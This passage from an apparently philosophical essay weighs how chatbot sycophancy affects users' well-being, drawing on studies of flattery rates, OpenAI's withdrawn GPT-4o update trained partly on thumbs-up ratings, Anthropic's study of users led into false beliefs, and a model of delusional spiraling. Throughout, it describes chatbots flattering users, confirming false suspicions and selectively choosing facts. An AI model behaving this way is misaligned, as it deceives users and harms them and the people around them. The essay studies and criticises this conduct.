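Companies have since replaced most of those models, but the newer ones still flatter. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for agreement. Grok 4.6 gave way or flattered in 26% of the conversations, GPT-6 Astra in 27% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64%. Five of the eight did so in roughly half or more. The researchers designed the conversations to provoke flattery and used another language model to grade them, so these are not everyday rates. 94% of the failures came after the chatbot's first reply, and failures were most common in conversations about family, friends and social life. If Martin's chatbot had begun by telling him to apologize, it might have changed its answer once he argued.

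Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four chatbots pairs of posts that told the same quarrel from opposite sides. They counted how often a chatbot cleared both writers of blame. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 43% of the pairs in its consumer version and 82% through its developer interface. ChatGPT, by contrast, was 24 percentage points more likely to clear both sides in its consumer version than through its developer interface. If Martin's brother also asks a chatbot about the dinner, each of them may get a verdict in his own favor.

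Chatbots flatter users partly because developers train them on users' approval. During training, a model writes many replies, reward signals score them, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added reward signals, including one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28.

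OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that user feedback can favor agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that its new training signals had together weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it before release liked it, and OpenAI followed their judgment. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

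A hedonist can agree with that diagnosis, because a thumbs-up is at most evidence of a few pleasant minutes. It is equally poor evidence of what the person wants for their life as a whole, which matters to many desire theorists.

### When warm support is not flattery

Martin's chatbot might have told him that he sounded exhausted and that it must hurt to be on bad terms with his brother, without saying that he was right to miss the dinner. Researchers disagree about whether this sort of kindness can be sycophantic.

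Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts in sycophancy and related subjects for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. The experts also rated 24 kinds of chatbot behavior from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Their average ratings clearly separated the behaviors, but individual experts often disagreed. A single expert's ratings scored only 0.18 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect.

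The disagreement was mainly about how a chatbot treats the user as a person. The experts generally recognized sycophancy when a chatbot adjusted its position to suit the user, either openly or by selecting what to mention. They also recognized unwarranted praise as sycophancy, rating it 1.74 on average. But when a chatbot was deferential only in its tone or in softening its criticism, the average rating was close to zero.

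The same kind words can be appropriate in one conversation and flattering in another. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) makes this point about politeness, empathy and rapport, all of which people reasonably expect from a chatbot. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore score whether the chatbot's judgment follows the evidence separately from whether the chatbot acknowledges what the user feels. In their example, a team leader believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A chatbot can recognize her frustration while telling her that a missed deadline does not prove intent.

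Warm support is not flattery if the warmth doesn't change the chatbot's judgment, nor is telling a user that he was right when the facts support it. Suppose Martin adds that he had a high fever on the night of the dinner. The chatbot should judge his absence less harshly because the fever is a new reason to do so, but not merely because he repeats that he was tired and sounds upset.

A chatbot can also be too cold or too critical. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, its rate of sycophancy fell from 27% to 3%, but its failure rate in conversations that tested sensitivity to users' feelings rose from 1% to 16%. An instruction to combine accuracy with proportionate warmth reduced sycophancy to 8% without making the model colder. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a model trained to push back may criticize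 users who have done nothing wrong.

A hedonist should therefore compare the flattering chatbot with one that sympathizes with Martin and also tells him to ring his brother. If the only alternative were a cold lecture, Martin might do better with the flattery.

### Who is worse off

Flattery could damage Martin's brother, their relationship, and Martin's character or self-knowledge. The table shows what different theories can count as harm in each case.

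| What the flattery may lead to | Who is worse off | What a hedonist counts | What another theory may count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brother never gets an apology | The brother | His hurt | His unfulfilled wish for an apology |
| The brothers grow apart | Martin, and probably his brother | Loneliness and missed good evenings | The loss of a close relationship in itself |
| Martin stops noticing his own faults | Martin | Any trouble this brings him later | Lost self-knowledge or a worse character in itself |

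The flattering advice harms Martin, the user, only if it damages the relationship, his character or his self-knowledge, but Cheng and colleagues mainly measured something that matters to the other party. When people wrote a letter to the person they had quarreled with, 75% of those who had received the critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering advice. This difference is a good reason to worry about sycophancy, but if Martin's brother deserves an apology and does not get one, the loss is to his brother rather than to Martin.

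To show that Martin was harmed, we would need to know what happened next. The experiments recorded people's intentions shortly after the advice, but nobody checked whether the flattered participants later lost friends. Some quarrels heal without an apology, and some people apologize too readily and resent it afterwards. The flattering chatbots were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This may explain why people became less willing to make amends, but for a hedonist, missing that point of view harms someone only if it leads to less pleasure or more displeasure.

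### How flattery could spoil other company

Hedonists have a more specific reply that does not depend on how the quarrel turns out. Martin, like Ruth, may enjoy other people less once he is used to a chatbot that always understands him, even if he sees them as often as ever.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several parts of this idea. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a flattering or a neutral chatbot, then imagined raising it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had talked to the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort (0.18 standard deviations) to make that person understand them. They also felt more strongly (0.26 standard deviations) that they had already talked the problem through enough. The researchers did not ask anyone to have the conversation, so these results reflect only expectations.

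In the three-week study, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it. The topics were possibly unwise personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support is most likely to do damage there.

People with the affirming chatbot were 0.19 points out of 7 less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one, but they did not feel less understood by other people. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the affirming chatbot, the difference was only 0.13 points, and in a statistical analysis this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. Martin's friends may be as understanding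 as they ever were, but the chatbot now seems to him almost as understanding.

A fall of 0.19 points looks trivial, but people usually spend far more time with each other than with a chatbot. Suppose Martin talks to his chatbot for 3 hours a week, and its flattery gives him 1 extra unit of pleasure an hour compared with a neutral chatbot. He also spends 20 hours a week with other people. Then:

*weekly change in hedonic balance = (3 × 1) − (20 × pleasure lost per hour of company)*

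Martin breaks even if each hour of company becomes 0.15 units less pleasant. If the drop is 0.1 units an hour, he gains 1 unit a week overall, and if it is 0.3 units, he loses 3. So a small loss of pleasure in each hour of company could outweigh a larger gain from the AI's flattery.

The three-week study does not show that this happened. The affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots did not differ in their effects on emotional well-being, which is a closer guide to hedonic balance than satisfaction with one part of life. A person may also judge his social life less satisfying while enjoying each evening as much as before. The researchers listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure and collected it in weekly surveys that the group without a chatbot did not take, so we cannot tell whether the affirming chatbot left people less satisfied than no chatbot would have. We also cannot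 tell whether the difference would grow or level off over months or years.

Flattering advice may also cause harm more slowly. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the social psychologist Anat Perry says that friction with other people feels bad but that we learn from it. If Martin never hears that he has been thoughtless, he may keep offending people without knowing why they stop inviting him. A hedonist can count every dull Saturday that results as part of the harm. This account is plausible and a longer study could test it, but the evidence for it so far is modest.

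### Is a worse character bad for its owner?

Suppose none of these bad effects occurs. Martin's brother forgives him without an apology, and they enjoy each other's company as much as they used to. Martin goes on consulting the chatbot after every quarrel, and over ten years he becomes a man who never thinks he is at fault. His easygoing friends put up with it cheerfully. His hedonic balance is as high as it would have been with an honest chatbot, so a hedonist must conclude that the flattery has not harmed him.

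Many people will agree that Martin has become a worse man, but that doesn't settle whether the change is bad for him. Aristotle is the best-known source for the view that it is. *Vice and Impoverishment* (Machek 2022) develops this view as a form of perfectionism. One of the most important human capacities for perfectionists is practical reason, the capacity to decide what to do.

On Aristotle's account, a vicious person has developed this capacity in the wrong direction. Small children lack virtue, but they are not vicious, because they cannot yet reason about how to act. A vicious adult may reason as skilfully as a good one, but he aims at the wrong things because he has learned by habit to see shameful actions as good. Each time he acts badly and enjoys it, the action seems a little more worth doing, and his skill at reasoning helps him find excuses. Eventually he does not even feel the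 inner conflict of a weak-willed person, who knows what he should do but fails to do it.

The fault then affects everything he uses the capacity for. On this argument, if reasoning well about how to live is part of what makes a life good for a human being, then reasoning in this corrupted way makes his life worse for him, however pleasant he finds it. Machek notes that Aristotle lists a life of reprehensible pleasures among the things that could make it better never to have been born. Martin's enjoyment therefore does not count in the chatbot's favor. The chatbot supplies an excuse and a little pleasure after each quarrel, which is the training that Aristotle describes.

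Critics reply that this argument confuses moral value with prudential value, which is how good a life is for the person living it. The argument may show that Martin is a poor example of a human being and that we have reason to disapprove of him, but it does not yet show that he is worse off. Machek reports that Aristotle himself distinguished the shameful from the harmful and the painful, and consistently connected vice with the shameful. Machek also acknowledges that perfectionists struggle to explain why a defect that never troubles a person should be bad for that person.

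Cases of self-sacrifice support the critics. Aristotle's example of a fine action is a soldier giving his life on the battlefield. We admire the soldier partly because he gave up so much of his own good for other people. If acting finely were always best for the person acting, it would be hard to see what he had sacrificed. The natural explanation is that the morally best action is not always best for the agent, in which case a morally worse character need not mean a worse life.

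An Aristotelian can correctly answer that the same thing may be both shameful and bad for the person who has it. Although the distinction between moral and prudential value allows this, the Aristotelian still needs a separate premise, that using practical reason well is good for the person who does so, whatever the results. Perfectionists already accept this premise, but the argument gives hedonists no reason to, because it starts from a theory of well-being they reject.

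Martin's case resembles that of Owen, whose chatbot praised his short stories. Owen has become worse at judging his endings, as Martin has at judging his conduct. If Martin's life is worse because this capacity is damaged, Owen's life should be worse for a similar reason. Some readers may feel that Martin's case is much more serious. A perfectionist may explain this by saying that practical reason matters more than literary judgment. But it seems at least as likely that we are reacting to how Martin treats other people, and that reaction is about his brother's interests as much as Martin's.

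The complaint about self-knowledge is the easiest to defend. Martin wrongly thinks that he is considerate, and this mistake might be bad for him even if no moral question were involved. A hedonist will treat it as she treats any other false belief.

The evidence that flattery changes character is also thin. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, had 31 people discuss moral dilemmas with an AI and found that sycophantic replies made them more confident in their decisions and less open-minded. But in the much larger three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found no effect on intellectual humility, which includes willingness to admit one may be wrong, and people with the affirming chatbot did not come to rate themselves more favorably against the average person. Aristotle thought that vice takes long habituation, so three weeks may be too short to reveal it.

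A desire theorist can avoid the dispute about moral value, because many people want to be decent. Martin asked the chatbot whether he had done anything wrong. If he wanted a true answer, or wanted to be a good brother, then the flattery frustrated that desire while making him think it was satisfied. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest. For someone like Martin at the start of the ten years, the frustrated desire explains the harm well, without any claim that vice is bad for everyone.

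The desire theory works less well for Martin at the end. By then he may no longer care whether he is fair to people and may want only to hear that he was right, which the chatbot always tells him. The theory then implies that flattery harms him less the more it corrupts him, unless the desire theorist appeals to his past desires or to the desires he would have if he saw himself clearly.

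## False beliefs that users are grateful for

After ten years of flattery, Martin no longer wants the truth about himself, so he has no complaint. Some real users have no complaint either, although their conversations went much worse. They came to believe something false, acted on it, lost money or friends, and thanked the chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes about 50 such cases from a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot from Anthropic, which employed two of the four researchers. It also describes about 50 cases in which users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and often regretted it immediately. If harm always shows up as regret, the chatbot harmed only the second group. That seems wrong, but theories of well-being disagree about why.

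### Classifying conversations without reading them

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. They imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might tell her that the forest is only scrubland, press her into ranking economic needs above nature against her own view, or draft a public comment that misstates her position. Any of these could lead her to do something she later regrets. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if she needs the skill to see the world accurately or to act on her values, so a driver who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered.

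A transcript rarely shows what a person deeply values. The researchers therefore mainly rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, on a scale from none to severe. For beliefs, the potential is mild if the chatbot lets a wrong statistic pass and severe if it confirms a delusion. They looked separately for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief.

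The conversations were private, so language models read them. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the rest and wrote short descriptions of what the user and the chatbot had done. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group, using illustrative phrases instead of the users' exact words. In a check, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

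Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of the conversations, about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer. Problems were much more common when the subject was personal. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. In most such cases, the user voices a suspicion, the chatbot confirms it without inventing anything, and the user builds on the confirmation.

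Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, values or actions, got a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. Anthropic adds that users tend to rate such conversations poorly once they appear to have acted on them. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall rate. These ratings cover whole conversations, from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply.

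### Fifty grateful users and fifty regretful ones

| | Users who sent AI-written messages | Users who adopted false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | They sent drafted or coached messages to partners, former partners and relatives | They came to believe in conspiracies, secret surveillance or hidden admirers, among other things |
| What they said afterwards | Many regretted it immediately and felt the words were not their own | Most went on believing, and some thanked Claude |
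| What it cost them | Quarrels, rejection, damaged relationships, crying and self-blame | Money, relationships, legal trouble, isolation and poorer health |
| Thumbs-up rate for this kind of case | Well below the baseline | Above the baseline |

The contrast is partly a product of how the researchers searched. They treated expressions of regret or resentment as evidence that a user had acted against her own values, so they would usually have missed someone who sent an AI-written message and was pleased with it. Unsurprisingly, the users they did find were sorry. For false beliefs, they looked for actions based on a misunderstanding. A user who acted on a false belief and later realized it was false should also have counted, so the lack of regret in that group is more informative.

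The method detects only what people say in the conversation. A user who later learns the truth has little reason to go back and tell Claude, so "went on believing" means until the end of the transcript, and some of these users may have had regrets afterward. The researchers think their figures for actual distortion (0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions) are probably too low for similar reasons. They also relied on a model to judge whether a belief was false. That judgment is reliable enough when a user thinks a dead person is stalking him, but less so when he thinks somebody has cheated him over a house.

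### Regret as a measure of harm

Nora, another invented user, is settling her late mother's affairs and finds £6,000 in withdrawals from the account the year before. She wonders whether her sister took it. The chatbot tells her the withdrawals are a clear sign of financial abuse. In fact their mother had spent the money on her roof. Nora hires a lawyer, stops speaking to her sister and thanks the chatbot for its help.

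People regret a decision only if they think it was a mistake. Nora's false belief keeps her from thinking so, and the more firmly she holds it, the less likely she is to feel regret. People can also regret following good advice. If an honest chatbot persuades Martin to ring his brother and the call goes badly, he may be sorry that evening and glad a year later. The users who regretted their messages could at least see what they had sent and how the other person took it, so their regret is reasonable evidence of harm. A lack of regret is much weaker evidence that no harm occurred, because the user may not have discovered the mistake.

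*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that developers should train chatbots on long-term measures, including sustained progress toward users' goals and reduced regret, instead of users' immediate approval. A follow-up after a month would improve on a thumbs-up because it would catch people who liked a reply and later wished they had ignored it. But a chatbot can reduce regret either by giving better advice or by leaving people unable to discover that the advice was bad. Nora would count as a success, and if her lawyer wins back the £6,000, she will also have reached her goal.

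The same proposal calls for chatbots that challenge users constructively without being paternalistic, which is closer to what Nora needed. Developers would have to reward this directly, because scores for regret might not produce it. Current training may not produce it either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts that invited disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. They then picked the best reply using a standard preference model, which predicts the replies people will like. This did not change the rate of disempowering replies much.

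For a hedonist, regret is evidence of the harm and also part of it, because it is unpleasant. If Nora learned the truth when it was too late to repair anything, the discovery would make her life worse. Hedonists can accept this, since most people would hesitate to tell a dying woman that she had wronged her sister forty years ago if the sister was already dead.

### Would she object if she knew?

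A desire theorist can say that the chatbot has already harmed Nora, whatever she feels. She wants to be right about her sister and she is wrong, so one of her desires is unfulfilled. Heathwood compares two people on a cloudy day, one of whom wants sunshine while the other doesn't care. The first seems worse off. He takes this to show that an unfulfilled desire could be a positive bad, something that makes a life worse in itself rather than just the absence of a good. He tentatively prefers another view, on which the basic bad is the presence of something a person is averse to. On that view too, Nora is worse off if she hates the thought of accusing an innocent person, because she is accusing one.

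But people who want sunshine usually know when they don't get it, and a hedonist will attribute the difference to their disappointment. Nora is not disappointed, so to call her worse off, the desire theorist must assume that an unfulfilled desire is bad for a person who thinks it is fulfilled.

Perhaps Nora has no clear desire of this sort and simply wants her lawyer to press on. An informed-desire theorist then asks what she would want if she knew about the roof. She would probably be horrified, and on this theory that makes her life worse now, even if she never learns the truth. But some of the horror would be distress at the discovery, which is not part of her actual life. The theorist would do better to ask what an informed Nora would choose for a Nora who will never find out. If she would still choose the truth, she objects to the false belief itself and not just to the shock.

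Not everyone would choose the truth. Some of Claude's users came to think that they were prophets or divine beings. On learning the facts, one of them might say that those were the happiest months of his life and that he would rather have been left alone. An informed-desire theorist would then have to accept that the belief did not harm him, except by leading him to frustrate other desires. Correcting Nora changes only one belief, about a bank account, but a man who has organized his life around a divine mission might need new friends, new plans and new values before he could take in the truth. It isn't clear why the wishes of the man he would become should settle what is good for him now.

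The test therefore works best for limited mistakes by people whose values stay the same once they are informed. Sharma and colleagues point out that a person can act entirely on her own values while badly misperceiving the world. Nora already cares about fairness and about her sister, and her informed objection would draw on those values.

### How an ideal reasoner could be misled

The flattery might have misled even a careful person in Nora's place. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether careful reasoning is enough protection. The user in the model is a Bayesian reasoner, who changes her confidence in a belief by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. In the paper's example, she is unsure whether vaccines are safe (they are) or dangerous. Each round of conversation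 has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 60% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot collects two facts, like headlines in the day's news. Each has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. In an impartial round, it picks at random and reports truthfully. In a sycophantic round, it makes whatever claim will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the claim is true.
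4. The user updates her confidence, and the next round begins.

Her update follows Bayes' rule:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the belief is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)*

The first version of the user assumes every reply is impartial. On that assumption, a report that points toward danger has a 60% chance of appearing if vaccines are dangerous and a 40% chance if they are safe, so it multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. A report that points toward safety divides those odds by 1.5. If she starts undecided, her confidence grows as follows.

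| Reports of danger minus reports of safety | Her confidence that vaccines are dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 12 | 99% |

The chatbot only supports what a user says in each round, with no plan to convince her of anything. But if its first few replies happen to suggest danger, she becomes more likely to voice that fear, and the chatbot then supports it further. Other users drift toward the truth by the same process.

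Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted how many users became 99% sure of the falsehood. Hardly any did with an impartial chatbot. The number rose significantly even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and reached half of users when every reply was, because the replies then didn't depend on the facts. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, deluded fewer users.

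The researchers then tried two remedies. One was to forbid the chatbot to say anything false. This reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to report. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot would report a fact that supports her 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot can find one 64% of the time, because the chance that at least one of its two facts points toward danger is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6).

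The other remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She didn't know how often it was, so she had to estimate that from its replies while also learning about vaccines. She did much better with the warning, but when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic, she was still more likely to be deluded than with an impartial chatbot. Above that level the flattery became obvious and she stopped trusting the chatbot. Users were still at some risk when the researchers combined both remedies. For a warned user, the chatbot that never lied was more dangerous than the one that did, probably because selectively chosen facts are harder to spot than made-up ones.

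"Ideal" describes only how the user updates. The unwarned user starts by falsely assuming that the replies are a fair sample of the facts. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, state the same assumption in a related model, in which the chatbot offers examples that fit the user's current guess. They prove that such conversations don't change the average belief in any hypothesis across many users. Individual users still become increasingly sure of the guess they happened to make.

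They also tested the idea on 557 people. Each person saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, with an AI supplying two more examples. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess that the numbers go up by two. If a chatbot answers that guess with 8, 10 and 12, the example fits the rule but doesn't show the player that the guess is wrong. Only 5.9% of players found the rule with an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, and 8.4% with a version instructed to confirm their guesses. With randomly chosen examples, 29.5% found it. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as the confirming one did. The game took about five minutes and had no stakes, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for any claim about delusions.

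The user in Chandra and colleagues' model is also more isolated than most people, since she hears about vaccines only from the chatbot, for up to 100 rounds. She has no preference about which answer is true, whereas many of the users Sharma and colleagues describe wanted confirmation, asked for it repeatedly and treated ordinary events as proof. The model shows that flattery could delude someone who does none of this, but not that real delusions usually arise this way. It also suggests that better reasoning might not have protected Nora, but that calling her sister probably would have.

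### Ignorance, false belief or unjustified belief

Objective list theorists and perfectionists can say that Nora's life is worse whether or not she wants the truth. Kauppinen (2022), in *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, supports this with the example of children raised by a cult or a totalitarian state that keeps them ignorant or teaches them a badly distorted picture of the world. The children need not be unhappy. Their guru might be kind, and they might grow up to pursue worthwhile aims successfully. Kauppinen thinks most of us would still agree that something important is missing or wrong in their lives.

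Lacking something good is different from having something bad, and it is hard to say exactly what the bad thing is here. In *An Introduction to Ill-Being*, Kagan asks what lowers well-being in the way that knowledge is supposed to raise it. The obvious answer, ignorance, would seem to make every life infinitely bad, as Heathwood notes, because there are infinitely many truths that even the best-informed person will never learn. Unjustified belief does not seem right either. Suppose that Nora's sister really had taken the money, and the chatbot had accused her on the same poor evidence. Nora's belief would be just as unjustified, but it seems odd to say that it would be just as bad for her.

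False belief is more promising, but philosophers disagree about whether it is bad when the person has good grounds for it. Thomas Hurka, who defends an objective list, thinks it isn't bad. The table follows Kauppinen's account of Kagan's and Hurka's views and adds Kauppinen's own.

| The user's state of mind | Kagan | Hurka | Kauppinen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false belief that her evidence supports | Bad in itself | No worse than having no belief | Not bad in itself |
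| A false belief that her evidence does not support | Worse | Bad in itself | Bad in itself if she inquired badly and failed to understand the subject |

An ideal Bayesian deluded by a chatbot belongs in the first row. She followed her evidence, but it was skewed. Kagan can say that her false belief makes her life worse in itself, but Hurka thinks the bad lies in violating the norms of reason, and she violated none. Kauppinen would count her reasoning as a partial success. The users who treated every coincidence as proof of a plot belong in the second row, where all three philosophers can find something bad in itself. So on two of the three views, whether the chatbot caused a positive bad depends on how well the user reasoned. This is awkward for anyone who wants to say that the chatbot harmed both kinds of user in the same way.

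Kauppinen draws the line there because he is a perfectionist who thinks that reason is one of the capacities that make us who we are. In forming beliefs, the aim of reason is to understand how things fit together, so a person does badly when her inquiry and its result both fail by that standard. On his view, and on Rice's objective list theory, isolated false beliefs are not bad in themselves. Kauppinen allows one exception, citing Anne Baril's *Doxastic Harm* (doxastic means "to do with belief"). Some true beliefs may be part of a good such as friendship, since it is hard to be friends with someone without correctly believing that she is well disposed toward you. Nora's belief that her sister robbed their mother may damage their relationship in this way from the moment she forms it, before she has missed a visit. The argument needs the premise that such relationships are good in themselves,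 which a hedonist rejects.

### The suffering that false beliefs cause

Hedonists reply that a false belief is bad for a person only when it causes her displeasure or deprives her of pleasure. They can agree that children in cults are usually badly off, because real cults tend to frighten people and narrow their lives. Kauppinen asks us to set those harms aside, but they may still influence our reaction, because we have never met a harmless guru. As with Owen, our reaction may also reflect disapproval of the deceiver or a generally useful habit of valuing truth. Critics may answer that the lives of the children in his example still seem to lack something after we allow for these explanations. Kauppinen's theory supports them only if we accept perfectionism, which he says he has not fully defended.

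The hedonist can explain Nora's harm without any of this. Suppose she used to have lunch with her sister every week, and each lunch gave her 3 units of pleasure. If she misses 50 lunches a year for ten years, she loses 1,500 units. Feeling vindicated gives her 2 units a day for 100 days, a total of 200. Compared with an honest chatbot that told her to ask her sister about the money, the flattering one leaves her 1,300 units worse off. She never regrets it and she blames her sister for the loss, but neither fact changes the total, because hedonism measures how a life feels and people can be wrong about what has made their lives feel worse.

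The grateful users in Sharma and colleagues' study are therefore less of a problem for hedonism than for measures based on regret or approval. As a group, they lost money, relationships and health, and got into legal trouble. Chandra and colleagues report that a support organization, the Human Line Project, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiraling, and that serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths. Families and journalists hear about the cases that end badly, so we can't infer much about the typical outcome from these figures, but some people clearly suffered terribly.

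Users can also be grateful for a belief that makes them unhappy. A man who believes that the police are watching him may thank the chatbot for taking him seriously and still be frightened every night. If the chatbot has strengthened that belief, a hedonist can count the fear itself as an immediate harm. If a man is instead delighted to believe that he is a prophet, the hedonist has to look for harm elsewhere, perhaps in his friends no longer visiting.

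The study lacks the comparison that a hedonist would need to show that the chatbot caused these losses. Many of the users already had suspicions and might have found encouragement on a web forum instead. Critics of hedonism also lack evidence, since they need cases in which a user adopted a false belief, enjoyed it and lost nothing else that they would have enjoyed. A few of the 50 users may fit that description, since some of the recorded actions are as minor as canceling a subscription, but the summary lists losses only for the whole group.

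## Lonely people who find comfort in a chatbot friend

Joan, another invented user, is a 76-year-old widow who can no longer manage the stairs from her flat. A niece phones on Sundays. Every evening Joan spends an hour talking to a companion AI she has named Bea. She has no false beliefs about Bea, and knows that it is software and does not miss her between conversations. But it asks about her knees and remembers the names of her former colleagues, and she is less lonely in the evenings than she was.

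Ruth could have joined a quiz team and Nora could have rung her sister, but Joan has nobody else to talk to in the evenings, so the fair comparison is with television or silence. If the companion leaves her less lonely than either of those would, and doesn't leave her worse off in other ways, a hedonist will say it is good for her. Some philosophers think it may still be bad for her in one respect, even if she never feels the harm.

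### How much relief a companion gives

Loneliness is unpleasant, so a hedonist can count any relief from it directly as a benefit. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) measured that relief in a set of experiments reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one, online workers answered the same short loneliness questionnaire before and after spending 15 minutes on an activity that the researchers assigned more or less at random.

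| Activity | People analyzed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

People who knew they were talking to software felt less lonely afterwards, which is encouraging for Joan. They improved about as much as people who talked to another participant. But that participant was a stranger typing for pay, and the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference between human and chatbot. The bottom row makes the chatbot look better than it should, because the researchers had told the people in that group to avoid all devices and all company. Watching YouTube is closer to what Joan would otherwise do, and the small improvement in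 that group may have been due to chance.

The researchers also excluded about half of the 601 people recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the study. They report that the results hold when they include those people.

In a second experiment, 314 people completed a week of talking to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day. Their loneliness fell, on average, from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it. A control group of 362 people only filled in the questionnaire. Their loneliness also fell, from 37.1 on the second day to 33.1 on the fifth. De Freitas and colleagues think this may be because people found the daily check-ins caring. The chatbot users were about as lonely before each conversation as the control group was, so the relief seems mostly to have worn off by the next day.

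This need not disappoint a hedonist, because if Joan talks to Bea every evening, she gets relief every evening, much as she would from a painkiller that does nothing for the underlying injury. But a week is a short time, and Kirk and colleagues found no clear gain in emotional or social health from a month of conversations. The people in these experiments were also ordinary online workers, not people confined to their homes. Joan might gain more than they did because she is lonelier, or less because a chatbot cannot supply what she misses.

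Chatbots seem to relieve loneliness by making people feel heard, which means sensing that someone has understood them and is paying attention. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that this feeling explained the relief better than the chatbot's conversational skill did. Some users report a much greater benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 3% of users of Replika, a companion app, said it had helped to stop them from killing themselves. These users may be wrong about what saved them, but if even a few are right, the benefit to them is enormous on almost any theory of well-being.

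### Why lonely users score lower

Other research looks much less favorable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. About 12% said companionship was their main reason for using it, and they reported lower well-being than the other users. The estimated gap was 0.48 (range 0.25 to 0.70), roughly the same as that between single people and people with partners. It was wider among those who used their chatbots more intensively or confided in them more. Among users as a whole, however, more intensive use went with higher well-being.

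The researchers measured companionship using people's stated main reason for using a chatbot, their descriptions of their chatbots, and 4,664 chat sessions that 237 participants had donated. Companionship was associated with lower well-being on all three measures.

This does not show that companionship with a chatbot made anyone unhappy. Zhang and colleagues questioned people only once, and unhappy people may be more likely to look for a companion, just as people in pain are more likely to take painkillers. Something else, such as bereavement or illness, could also cause both the unhappiness and the use of a chatbot.

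An invented example shows how misleading such a gap can be. Suppose that, without a companion, 100 isolated people would have a well-being of 3 and 100 well-connected people would have 6. Suppose also that a companion raises anyone's well-being by 0.5 and that isolated people are more likely to get one.

| | Isolated people | Well-connected people | Average of everyone in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
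| Use a companion | 60 people at 3.5 | 10 people at 6.5 | 3.9 |
| Do not use one | 40 people at 3 | 90 people at 6 | 5.1 |

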